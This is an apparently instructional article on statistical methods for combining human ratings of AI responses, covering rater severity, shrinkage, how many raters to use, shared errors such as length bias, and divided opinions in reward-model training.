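Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate severity and quality at the same time. A simple version of the one in *Rating the Raters*, adapted to helpfulness, would be:

*log-odds of giving score s rather than s − 1 = quality of the response − severity of the rater − threshold for score s*

The model estimates the quality of each response, so it doesn't require all raters to have received equally good ones. But the responses they rate must still overlap. If two groups of raters have no responses in common, the model can't separate the effect of stricter raters from that of weaker responses without further assumptions.

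Kartáč and colleagues used a model of this type to combine three experts' ratings of how much harm a veterinary claim could do. They gave each expert a separate set of thresholds, which, unlike a single adjustment for severity, can account for someone who readily gives a 3 but almost never a 5.

Severity may also change with the material or over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes earlier models for assuming that a rater is equally strict toward everyone they assess and that this strictness never changes. If Beth is severe only about digressions, adding the same correction to all her scores will make those for concise answers too high and leave those for rambling answers too low. If raters become harsher as they tire, the correction has to account for the order in which they rated the responses.

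### Pulling uncertain averages toward the middle

A very high average from only two raters is probably partly luck. Shrinkage allows for this by moving each average toward the mean of all responses:

*adjusted score = overall mean + ICC(k) × (response's average − overall mean)*

ICC(*k*) is the right weight because it is the share of the variance in responses' average scores that comes from real differences in quality. If it is 0.56, then on average 56 percent of the distance between a response's average score and the overall mean is real, and the rest is rater error.

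Suppose the overall mean is 3.5 and single-rater reliability is 0.30:

| | Number of raters | Average score | ICC(*k*) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 4.8 | 0.46 | 4.1 |
| Response B | 10 | 4.5 | 0.81 | 4.3 |

Response A has the higher average, but response B is more likely to be better because its average comes from more raters. If every response had the same number of raters and the same rater variance, shrinkage would not change the order, but it would still bring the scores closer to the true quality. For three raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.30, shrinkage reduces the expected squared error by 44 percent.

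Shrinkage, which pulls all scores toward a common mean, is useful for judging individual responses but can mislead when comparing models. If one model's responses are better, shrinkage understates its lead. Plain averages are better for comparing models because random errors largely cancel over many responses.

Shrinkage also improves estimates of rater severity. Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across raters, and each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point around that rater's mean. If a new rater's first five scores average one point below everyone else's, the best correction is only 0.56 points, because those five responses may have been poor. If the gap is still one point after 50 scores, the best correction is 0.93 points. These corrections work only when the project assigns responses to raters at random.

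### Comparing one rater with the others

A researcher who checks a rater against an average should leave that rater's scores out of the average. Otherwise the rater's errors affect both sets of scores being compared, which makes the match look closer than it is. The table shows the expected correlations when single-rater reliability is 0.30, and when all the scores are random.

| Raters in total | With the average of the others | With an average that includes the rater | With an average that includes the rater, if all scores are random |
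|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

With three raters, including a rater's own scores in the average nearly doubles that rater's correlation with it. Even if all three scored at random, each would have an expected correlation of 0.58 with the average. The inflation is smaller in larger groups because each rater contributes less to the average.

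When He and colleagues compared people with automatic judges on software-engineering ratings, they left each rater out of the average that rater was compared with. For a fair comparison, the judge should be compared with the same average as the person. If a researcher compares Rosa with the average of Imran and Beth, the judge should also be compared with that average, since an average of all three would be less noisy and so easier to match.

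Noise in the raters' average also limits how strongly any judge's scores can correlate with it. Even a judge that tracked quality perfectly would have a correlation of only √ICC(*k*) with the average. For three raters with an ICC(*k*) of 0.56, that maximum is 0.75. If a judge's observed correlation is 0.60, its estimated correlation with the underlying quality is higher, at 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

### Nine raters as the reference for two automatic judges

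Tiwari's study, in which nine people scored GPT-2's responses from 0 to 100, had almost no rater noise. The reliability of their average score, measured by ICC(2,*k*), was 0.996. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same figure from the average correlation between pairs of raters, which was 0.967, so averaging added little reliability. The average of only three raters would have reached 0.99.

Tiwari used the average of nine people's scores as the reference for two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored every response three times, following a written guide.

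| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human average | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount by which it scored too high | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |

Because the reference is so steady, the low correlations must come from the judges. LLaMA's scores were also far too high. Subtracting 23 points from each would correct that but leave the correlation at 0.275. Response length explains little of the disagreement either, since the correlations were 0.265 and 0.364 after Tiwari controlled for it.

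Averaging improves these judges' scores much less than it improves those of human raters whose errors are independent. LLaMA's scores for the same response typically varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so more runs would mostly repeat the same mistakes. Combining the two judges would help only slightly. Their scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, more than either judge's did with people's, and the average of their standardized scores would correlate at about 0.35 with the human average.

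The study demonstrates the method clearly, but it is a poor guide to current practice because its responses had a median length of 77 characters, about one short sentence, and much stronger judges now exist.

### More responses or more raters for each

A project that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 responses, or have ten people rate each of 100. The better choice depends on what the project wants to know. For *N* responses with *k* raters each, the standard error of a model's average score is:

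*√((V + R/k) / N)*

The table uses the figures for long answers, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for true quality and 1.2 for raters' scores.

| Raters per response | Responses | Standard error of the model's average | Standard error of one response's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

One rater per response is best for measuring a model's average score, because each rating then also covers a new response. Scoring individual responses, for example to decide which to keep as training data, requires several raters per response.

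Riley and colleagues found the same for translation systems. Rankings were more stable when one person rated each translation than when two people rated half as many. They also cite a 2015 finding that a translated segment needs at least 15 ratings for an accurate score. The two results are compatible because the first is about ranking systems and the second about scoring single segments.

One rater per response is less attractive when new responses are expensive. The most efficient number of raters is then:

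*k = √((cost of a new response / cost of one more rating) × (R / V))*

If writing a prompt and obtaining a response costs four times as much as a rating, the figures above imply 3 raters per long answer and 1.5 per short answer, where the standard deviation between raters is 0.6. Long answers may therefore justify more raters even when the only goal is to rank models.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also supports spreading ratings out. It uses a few people's labels to predict how a larger panel will label the emotions in a conversation. In three datasets, a second extra label on the same item improved the predictions only 32 to 38 percent as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

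In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated comparisons of two models on numerical scores. They found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and they recommend many more for some purposes. With the total number of ratings fixed, rating fewer items as many as 100 times each could give more repeatable results.

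Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to labels and showed that the number of ratings needed, and how to spread them across conversations, depends on the measure. One test, based on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, tried to distinguish a model that reproduced the human labels from a slightly worse one. This took 1,000 ratings, with one per conversation, when the measure was how often each model matched the majority vote, but only 500, with 80 per conversation, when it was how closely each model matched the full spread of opinion.

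Those 500 ratings would cover only about six conversations, far too few to represent what users ask. Six were enough partly because the simulation added some noise to the worse model's labels on every conversation. A real model may do well on most prompts and badly on a few kinds, which a small sample could miss. The simulated models also produced as many labels per conversation as the human raters, so human ratings alone do not account for the gain.

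Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, advise projects to add items when they care about the majority vote and raters when they care about the range of opinion. They say that capturing the range often takes more than ten raters per item. A developer who wants to know whether an answer like the sourdough response divides people would need that many, but one who only wants to rank two models usually would not.

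All these calculations treat each rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) reran the simulations with real datasets that identify each rater. In one dataset, the same people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed to compare models on majority-vote accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

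A project has to consider how many raters it employs as well as how many ratings it collects. Suppose raters differ in how strongly they prefer one model's style to another's, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With four raters, those differences alone give the measured gap between the models a standard error of 0.25, however many responses each person scores. With 25 raters, the standard error falls to 0.10.

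## When the average score misleads

Adding raters makes an average score more accurate only to the extent that their errors differ. The average can also mislead even when no rater has made an error, because it doesn't show whether raters agreed on a middling score or split between high and low ones.

### Errors that raters share

The formula *σ²/k* treats the average score of the whole pool of raters as the true quality, so any mistake the whole pool shares counts as part of the quality. If quality instead means what the scores are supposed to measure, such as how much a response really helps the user, raters' errors are likely to be correlated.

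If each rater's error has a variance of *s²*, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the sum of *k* errors consists of *k* variances of *s²* and *k(k − 1)* covariances of *rs²*. Dividing by *k²* gives the variance of the average error:

*error variance of the average = s² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k*

The table shows how much of a single rater's error variance is left after averaging.

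| Number of raters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 50 | 2% | 22% | 51% |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten raters still leaves 28 percent of a single rater's error variance, about as much as averaging 3.6 independent raters would. Adding more raters can't bring it below 20 percent, so even thousands of them reduce the variance no more than five independent raters would.

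Reliability statistics don't reveal this problem, and shared errors raise them. Suppose quality and each rater's error both have a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, two raters' scores correlate at 0.50, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for the average of ten. If the errors correlate at 0.2, the scores correlate at 0.60 and the calculated reliability rises to 0.94, but quality accounts for 78 percent of the variance in the averages, down from 91 percent.

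Recruiting raters from different backgrounds can reduce the error in an average score more than recruiting extra raters of the same kind. Suppose raters' errors correlate at 0.2 within a pool but not between pools. The average of five raters from each of two pools has 18 percent of a single rater's error variance, compared with 28 percent for ten raters from one pool. This works only if the pools make different mistakes, which a researcher can't assume just because the pools differ in age or nationality.

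### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), gives an early example of an error that raters probably share. The researchers told language models, all now old, to answer in different tones. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

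| Tone the model was told to use | Responses with an error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers missed most of the errors the researchers found, and the gap was widest for confident responses. A developer who relied on the workers' ratings would conclude that a confident tone made the model more accurate. The researchers found more errors in confident responses, but they checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so the increase from 12.5 to 24.6 percent could be due to chance. They also had a hypothesis about tone, so their own judgments are an imperfect standard.

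Agreement among the crowd workers was a poor indicator of whether they were missing errors. In an earlier round with similar material, Gwet's AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues describe as good. But AC1 tends to be high when a label is rare, and raters who all overlook the same error are counted as agreeing.

Combining the marks by majority vote may also have hidden some errors. If each of four raters independently notices an error 20 percent of the time, and a tie counts as half a detection, the vote yields a detection only about 10 percent of the time. For faults that are easy to miss, a project may do better to check every response that even one rater marks.

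The study also found that raters shared an error about irrelevant answers. As an attention check, some pairs included a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Raters correctly gave this response the lower score more than 97 percent of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgments. If so, raters might agree that a completely irrelevant answer is inaccurate even when every statement in it is true.

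### Long answers

The best recent test of whether raters share a preference for longer answers is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and practicing lawyers chose the better document in each pair. They chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9 percent of the time. That document was also longer in 99.3 percent of pairs, so we can't tell from these choices alone whether the lawyers preferred quality or length.

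To separate the two, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document so that it was longer than the better one by as many words as it had been shorter. If the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs. They had chosen the better document in 70.3 percent of the original pairs, but in only 43.7 percent of the new ones.

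Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it:

*share before = 50% + Q + L*

*share after = 50% + Q − L*

*L*, the part associated with length, is 13.3 percentage points, and *Q*, the part due to everything else, is 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage, although the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 44 to 94 percent. If the documents were equally long, the lawyers would choose the better one about 57 percent of the time.

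Some of this effect may be justified. A longer legal document can cover more exceptions, and the rewritten versions may have been better as well as longer. The lawyers also weren't noticeably more likely to choose the longer document when the difference in length was larger.

But if the effect is largely a bias, pooling the lawyers' choices makes that bias look like expertise. In the original study, about 17 lawyers compared each combination of quality levels for each task. If each lawyer independently has a 67 percent chance of choosing the better document, the majority will be right 93 percent of the time, but if that chance is 57 percent, the majority will be right only 72 percent of the time. In the reversed pairs, the majority of 17 lawyers would favor the weaker document 70 percent of the time. Adding raters would make this wrong result more likely, and the majority of 101 would favor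 the weaker document about 90 percent of the time.

Other recent studies also find that people prefer longer responses, but they report only associations. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyzed user votes and found that an answer about 2.7 times as long won 13.9 percentage points more often. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared several features of responses and found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings. But the estimated weights for all the features together predicted only 54.8 percent of people's later choices between two responses from the same model, barely better than chance. A shared preference that is too weak to predict one person's choices can still affect an average, because differences between individuals cancel out.

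The effect of length also varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not distinguish them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with answer quality on safety-critical criteria.

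Automatic judges may not correct a bias toward long answers, because many of them also score longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a 0.59-point higher score from language models, even when comparing scores that the same judge gave to answers to the same question. If people and automatic judges both favor length, they will agree more often for that reason alone.

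### Groups that write their own rules

Raters can also acquire a shared error during training, when project leaders have them discuss their disagreements and write rules for difficult cases.

In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) simulated this with six pairs of researchers. All the pairs rated chatbot replies on the same three qualities, using five-point scales and the same one-sentence definitions. After each round, each pair discussed its disagreements, and eventually it wrote guidelines. The target was an average kappa of 0.7.

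Two pairs rated the same 50 replies again after each discussion until they reached the target, then repeated the process with new replies. Both succeeded, though their agreement fell when they first moved to new replies. The other four pairs rated new replies every time, and none reached 0.7. Some of the successful pairs' agreement may therefore have come from remembering how they had settled particular cases.

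The two successful pairs interpreted "information content" differently, so the members of each pair agreed more with each other than with the other pair. One pair rated how specific a reply was, and the other counted its sentences and checked its facts. A long but vague reply could therefore score well with one pair and badly with the other. Two of the remaining pairs gave low scores to replies that added nothing new, while the other two gave such replies at least a 3 if they were relevant.

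Lee and colleagues then gave each set of guidelines to crowd workers. The table shows the kappa between workers.

| Guidelines | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers used group 1's | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both workers used group 2's | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used group 1's, the other group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Same guidelines, average for groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
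| Different guidelines, average for groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers usually agreed more when they used the same guidelines than when they used different ones, especially on humanlikeness. The gap was small for appropriateness, which all six groups had interpreted similarly, as whether the reply made sense in context. Agreement was mostly low even under the same guidelines, although the workers had qualified by reaching a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task. The written guidelines evidently conveyed only part of what the pairs had worked out in conversation.

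Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items. Each group's average score was highly reliable, but the two groups agreed less with each other, so a reliable average in one group did not guarantee a match with the other's. Agreement between the groups was highest with scores from 0 to 5 and lowest with scores from 0 to 10.

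### Different opinions with the same average

Suppose four people score one response 1, 1, 5 and 5, and another 3, 3, 3 and 3. Both responses average 3, but none of the four gave the first one a 3. The standard deviation is 2.3 for the first response and 0 for the second.

Two responses with the same average score can need different changes. A response that satisfies none of the raters needs improvement. When a response already satisfies half of them, changing it to please the rest could make it worse for those who like it. If the split is over length, for example, a developer could have the model give a short answer and offer to say more.

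Developers lose this information when they train a reward model on one combined label for each pair of responses. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on the causes of split preferences covered MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tested what the resulting models do with such pairs. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single reward and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

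*probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))*

The researchers trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every rater's choice. The table shows the average probability that the models assigned to the response they scored higher. A value of 0.50 would mean that they scored both responses equally.

| Pairs of responses | MultiPref, majority's choice | MultiPref, every choice | HelpSteer2, majority's choice | HelpSteer2, every choice |
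|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposes the majority's preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Raters split | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Raters split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The reward models favored one response about as strongly when raters split as when they agreed. Training on every rater's choice made the models less confident overall, but barely helped them distinguish pairs that split raters from pairs they agreed on. A language model trained with these rewards would learn to produce what one group of raters preferred as if all of them had preferred it.

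Suppose four raters compare responses A and B on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 5 (B is much better). Ratings of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 3, 3, 3, 3 have the same average, although the first group is split between strong preferences and the second agrees that the responses are equally good. Even a perfectly trained Bradley-Terry model could not distinguish the two cases, because the best it can do in either one is give both responses the same reward.

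Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. One kind predicts an average and a variance, so a response that people either love or hate should have a high variance. Another kind, for HelpSteer2, predicts how likely a rater is to give each score from 1 to 5, and a response counts as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

The test measured how well each model distinguished pairs with strongly split preferences from pairs on which raters agreed. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the model ranks every split pair as more divisive than every agreed one. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The models that predicted an average and a variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model that predicted all five scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Predicting an average and a variance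 did not make the models worse at identifying which response people preferred. Even the model that scored 0.65 would rank an agreed pair as more divisive than a split one about a third of the time, so it could help choose which responses need more raters but could not replace those raters.

Asking a language model to predict how people would disagree is not yet reliable either. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict the share of people who would choose each label on five datasets, including HelpSteer2. They compared models trained to reason through problems with one correct answer to ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the real split in only 18 percent of comparisons. The models in the study are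 no longer current, but training that rewards one correct answer could plausibly have the same effect on newer ones.

### Medians, votes and estimated error patterns

The median, or middle score, is less sensitive than the mean to one unusual rating. If three people give a response a 5 and a fourth gives it a 1 by accident, the mean is 4 but the median is still 5. But if the fourth person gave it a 1 because they found a serious mistake, the median doesn't reflect it.

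The median can also change abruptly when raters are divided. If six of ten raters give a 5 and four give a 1, the median is 5 and the mean is 3.4. If two of the six switch to a 1, the median falls to 1, while the mean falls only to 2.6. Majority vote has the same weakness. Both methods work best when most raters are right and the rest have made mistakes. Neither helps with scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5, where the median is 3 and the vote is a tie.

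A vote also counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method that estimates each rater's error pattern and the correct labels together, without a gold standard. It starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote, and calculates how often each rater gives each label when the provisional label is, say, "off-topic". It then re-estimates the correct labels, giving more weight to raters whose labels carry more information, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

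For example, suppose the method estimates that rater A calls 90 percent of off-topic responses off-topic, along with 10 percent of on-topic ones. For raters B and C, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. Rater A calls a new response off-topic, and the other two call it on-topic. If half of all responses are off-topic, the odds that this one is off-topic are:

*(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1*

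The estimated probability that the answer is off-topic is therefore 80 percent, even though most raters said "on-topic". Unlike a correction for severity, the method can account for a rater who confuses two particular labels but is accurate on the rest.

These estimates depend on three assumptions: each response has one correct label, raters make errors independently once that label is fixed, and each rater has the same error pattern for every response. Shared errors violate the second assumption. If nine of ten raters tend to overlook false statements in confident prose, the tenth, who looks everything up, will seem to report errors that don't exist. The method will then give that rater's labels less weight when it should give them more.

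The first assumption fails when raters' opinions are divided. If most raters think like Rosa, who gave the sourdough response a 5, the method will treat Beth's low scores for digressions as errors. The method therefore works much better for questions such as whether a response mentions mould than for questions about overall helpfulness.

A project can keep the whole distribution of ratings instead of choosing a single correct label, but this takes more raters. If opinion is evenly divided, the observed share on each side has a standard error of 22 percentage points with five raters and 10 points with 25. The distribution also includes careless ratings, and it can't show which ones they are.

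### When several scores are defensible

Even a full distribution of scores can mislead if each rater must choose one score but would have accepted others. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every rating they consider reasonable.

For example, the response sets behind Rosa, Imran and Beth's scores of 5, 3 and 2 could look like either of these:

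| | Rosa | Imran | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score they all accept | 3, 4 or 5 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| No score they all accept | 5 only | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |

In the first row, all three raters would accept a 3, and their scores differ only because each had to pick a single rating. In the second row, they actually disagree. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single ratings aren't enough to recover the response sets unless the instructions tell raters which rating to choose when more than one seems reasonable.

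This affects tests of automatic judges. A judge might treat the same ratings as reasonable that people do but choose differently among them, which would lower its score on standard agreement measures. Another judge might score higher because it matches people's final choices more often, even though it treats different ratings as reasonable.

The researchers tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks and measured how well each would do in practical uses, such as deciding which responses to filter out. The judges that scored best when compared with single human ratings performed as much as 31 percent worse in these uses than those chosen using response sets.

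That figure depends on a simulation, because the datasets contained only single ratings from people. Guerdan and colleagues collected response sets from the language models and modeled those of the human raters. They varied how often a rater who had chosen the negative option would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had observed in the models. The study shows that ignoring response sets can lead to a poor choice of judge, but the size of the effect with real people is unknown.

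The paper's simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, a project can ask for response sets, though these may take raters more effort. A project that already has single ratings can collect both single ratings and response sets for a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items with both worked almost as well as having response sets for everything. If only single ratings are available, it is usually better to compare the judge's distribution of ratings with the human distribution than to compare majority labels.

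### When one number is enough

Many decisions require a single number, such as which of two models to release or which to rank first on a leaderboard. If raters' errors are independent and their opinions don't differ much, the average is a good summary, and more complicated methods may only add assumptions.

An average can also be useful when opinions differ. If the raters resemble the users, the average helpfulness score estimates how satisfied a randomly chosen user would be. Treating scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5 as equal to four scores of 3 is then a deliberate choice to let one person's gain make up for another's loss. That may be reasonable for film recommendations, but less so for advice about medication, where a 1 could mean someone is harmed.

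Reporting the standard deviation beside the average preserves most of the information the average leaves out and requires no new ratings. For a yes-or-no question, the share of raters who said yes already describes the whole distribution. On a five-point scale, the average and standard deviation together can distinguish divided raters from raters who all gave middling scores, although a standard deviation from only three or four people is a rough estimate.

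Different patterns of scores can still have the same average and standard deviation. Scores of 1, 4 and 4 have the same average (3) and standard deviation (1.7) as scores of 2, 2 and 5, even though one rater strongly dislikes the first response and one loves the second. A team that worries about rare but serious failures should therefore also report how many raters gave the lowest score, and read their reasons.
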